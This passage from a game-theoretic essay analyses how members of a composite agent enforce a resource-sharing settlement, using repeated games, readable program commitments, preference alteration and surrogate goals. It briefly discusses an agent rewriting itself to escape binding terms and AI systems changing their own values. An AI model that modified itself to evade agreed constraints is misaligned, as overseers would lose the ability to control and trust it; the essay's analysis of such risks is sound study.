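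Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, model when this happens for another kind of rigging, in which a gene reaches more offspring by altering a trait in a way that harms the organism. The rest of the genome shares the harm but not the benefit. In the basic model, a gene that suppresses the alteration spreads if suppression harms the organism less than the alteration does. In one numerical example, suppression reduces the organism's offspring by 15 per cent, so a suppressor would spread against an alteration that reduces them by 20 per cent but not against one that reduces them by 10 per cent. By the example's formulas, a gene whose alteration falls just below the 15 per cent threshold could reach about 63 per cent of the offspring instead of half. Scott and West also find that altering genes tend to evolve stronger effects, which makes suppression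 more likely, and that the majority of genes generally prevails over a small group.

A composite agent might therefore have to tolerate some cheating. If policing the lottery used up 1 unit, the other members would have no reason to stop B from quietly taking half a unit. The comparison also works poorly for A and B, since a pair has no majority to restrain either of them. A suppressor gene needs many generations to spread, whereas members who face one large expansion would need the enforcer in place before they voted.

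### Repeated dealings

Two members without a guard could still enforce a settlement by punishing each other for breaking it. Suppose the stock yields 20 units every year, and the settlement gives B 11 of them. B could break the settlement and take 17 this year, a gain of 6. A would then stop cooperating, and B would get 10 instead of 11 in every later year.

Let g be the one-off gain from breach, ℓ the loss in each later round, and δ the discount factor from one round to the next. The later losses are together worth δℓ + δ²ℓ + δ³ℓ and so on, so B has no reason to break the settlement if

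g ≤ ℓ × δ/(1 − δ)

With a one-time gain of 6 and a loss of 1 in each later round, the threat deters B only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 6, which requires δ to be at least 6/7, or about 0.857. The discount factor δ also reflects any doubt about whether the dealings will continue. If B values next year's units at 95 per cent of this year's but sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the arrangement will end anyway, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which is slightly too low for the threat to deter B.

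The threat works only if B would still need A after a breach. If an expansion let B keep 16 units every year without A's help, breaking the settlement would bring B 5 extra units a year with no later loss, and the condition would fail however patient B is. Repeated dealings therefore protect A during many small expansions but may fail at the one that shifts power most. B's good conduct in earlier rounds is also weak evidence of how it would act in that round, because B would have behaved the same way whether it was loyal or waiting for a chance to breach.

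The members could try to keep B dependent on A. If only A could operate some of the new machines, B would still lose something each year by driving A away. The members might have to choose an expansion that yields less, say 18 units a year instead of 20, with A and B getting 9 each. A would get as much as under the promise of 9 out of 20. B would get 9 instead of 11, but A would have reason to believe that B would keep sharing.

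Ngo considers a similar argument for an agent's dealings with its own later versions. He asks what would make agreements between subagents binding without outside enforcement, since a later version may be under great pressure to break a burdensome commitment that a mistaken earlier version made. The earlier version may also be too limited to predict whether its successor will keep the commitment. Ngo's tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so a habit of self-trust could benefit every version. He leaves open whether such a habit would be stable. The argument is again weakest for a version that no longer needs the next one, for example because it has already used the resources irreversibly.

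### Commitments that members can read

Members may not need a history of good conduct if they can inspect one another directly. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 for players who choose computer programs to act for them, where the programs can read each other's text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray, but each does better still by betraying the other. If both choose a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and betrays otherwise, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program, even though they play only once.

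A and B could use the same device. A would inspect whatever controls B's later behaviour, and vote for the expansion only if it found an instruction to hand over 9 of the 20 units. They would need no guard, because B would enforce the terms against itself. But A has to know that the instruction it reads is the one B will follow after the expansion. If B can edit itself before then, A has learned only what B intends now. People can't read each other in this way, and often don't understand their own motives. The device seems better suited to software, though being able to open a program's file doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it.

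Commitments of this kind can also cause the failure they are supposed to prevent. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes how two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both could lock in the demand before either saw what the other had done. A and B would then each demand 12 units from a stock of 20. Neither could back down, and both would stay at 5.

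The Center doubts that members would promise to withdraw their demands if those demands proved incompatible. A member known to back down invites the other to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment without an escape clause.

The Center's agenda mainly concerns what it calls safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents keep their demands but make a clash less harmful. For example, they might agree to accept the outcome of a simulated war rather than fight a real one. They don't have to agree on what would be fair, which may be the hardest thing for members with different goals to do.

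Making a clash less harmful would not be enough to bring about the expansion, but a stronger result, which the Center attributes to a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, would be. Under certain assumptions, agents can commit to fallback outcomes that leave none of them worse off than if it had fully accepted the others' demands. If either A or B accepted the other's demand for 12 of the 20 units, it would get 8, so each could count on at least 8 even if their demands clashed. If they got exactly 8 each, they would waste 4 units, but both would still have 3 more than if they had refused. The waste is useful because a member that demands too much then gets no more than it would have got by giving in.

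The assumptions are strong. Each agent must be able to check how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, including ones nobody made. Otherwise A might fear that B had raised its demand because it knew a clash would do B little harm. The agents also need suitable beliefs about how agents that refuse to take part will bargain. They may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. The Center lists several of these points as open research questions.

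### Members that change what they want

A member can also commit itself by altering its own preferences, and the Center counts such changes as commitments. Suppose A and B would each have 5 units without the expansion, and they divide the 20 units by the Nash bargaining solution, so each gets 10. Before they bargain, B alters itself so that anything less than 12 units is no better to it than a failed expansion. The two then evenly split only the 3 units left after A's 5 and B's 12, so A gets 6.5 and B gets 13.5.

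A still gains by agreeing, so it may well accept. But if A had made the same change to itself, satisfying both would take 24 units, and the expansion would fail. The result is the same as when both demand 60 per cent, except that now neither regrets its own demand.

Which alteration benefits B depends on the agent's rule. If the agent maximises the sum of its members' satisfaction, B can get 18 of the 20 units by making itself care three times as much about each unit, just as it did when the expansion tripled its satisfaction. Under the product rule, that change doesn't affect the division, but B's new minimum of 12 does. Letting the members inspect one another doesn't prevent either alteration, because B really has the preferences that A would find.

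The members could base the division on their preferences at some earlier date. The record must then store those preferences along with the terms, and it must date from before any member anticipated the bargain. Even that isn't enough if B keeps its veto. The old preferences would give B 10 units, which the altered B regards as no better than failure, so it could still hold out for more. The settlement must either bind B before B can alter itself or remove B's veto over the expansion.

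A ban on all such changes would exclude some useful ones. The Center describes surrogate goals, which an agent adds so that others will threaten the new goal instead of something it originally valued. Suppose B can threaten to burn A's manuscripts. A might come to care slightly more about a stack of blank paper, while giving in to threats no more often than before. B would then do at least as well by threatening the paper, and if B carried out the threat, the manuscripts would be safe. The Center warns that a strict rule against an AI system changing its values could prevent this, and suggests a narrow exception. Someone would then have to judge which changes qualify, and a member that gained from the judgement could not be trusted to make it.

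If an agent can rewrite itself, B can escape a settlement by replacing the part of the agent that stores it. One protection is to require A's consent for any change to the record, the count or the guard. The members can still renegotiate when both want to, but A can also hold out for more whenever an improvement to the agent touches one of those parts. Keeping those parts small and separate from the rest of the agent would reduce the number of improvements that A could block.

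### What full enforcement costs

The more completely the terms bind, the less the members have left to decide. If a settlement fixes every later division and nobody can alter it, B no longer gains anything from its greater strength, and A has no use for its veto. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts have a similar result, since members sign away their vetoes until a single ranking describes what the group does. Someone who watched such an agent acquire and spend resources could predict its behavior without knowing that it had ever had members. It would expand readily, but as a single agent does, because the bargaining that made it composite would already be over.

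The members would also be bound by any mistakes in the terms. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose most important goal is to get his soul into heaven, but who later learns enough to conclude that neither souls nor heaven exist. Suppose an earlier settlement within him had reserved a third of his time for that goal. If it were fully binding, he would have to keep spending that time on something he no longer thought possible. Ngo thinks it would be sensible to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive. But some part of him would have to decide what the old goal now amounts to and how much time it still deserves. If the other parts decide, they can give the time to themselves, which would leave the division unsettled again.
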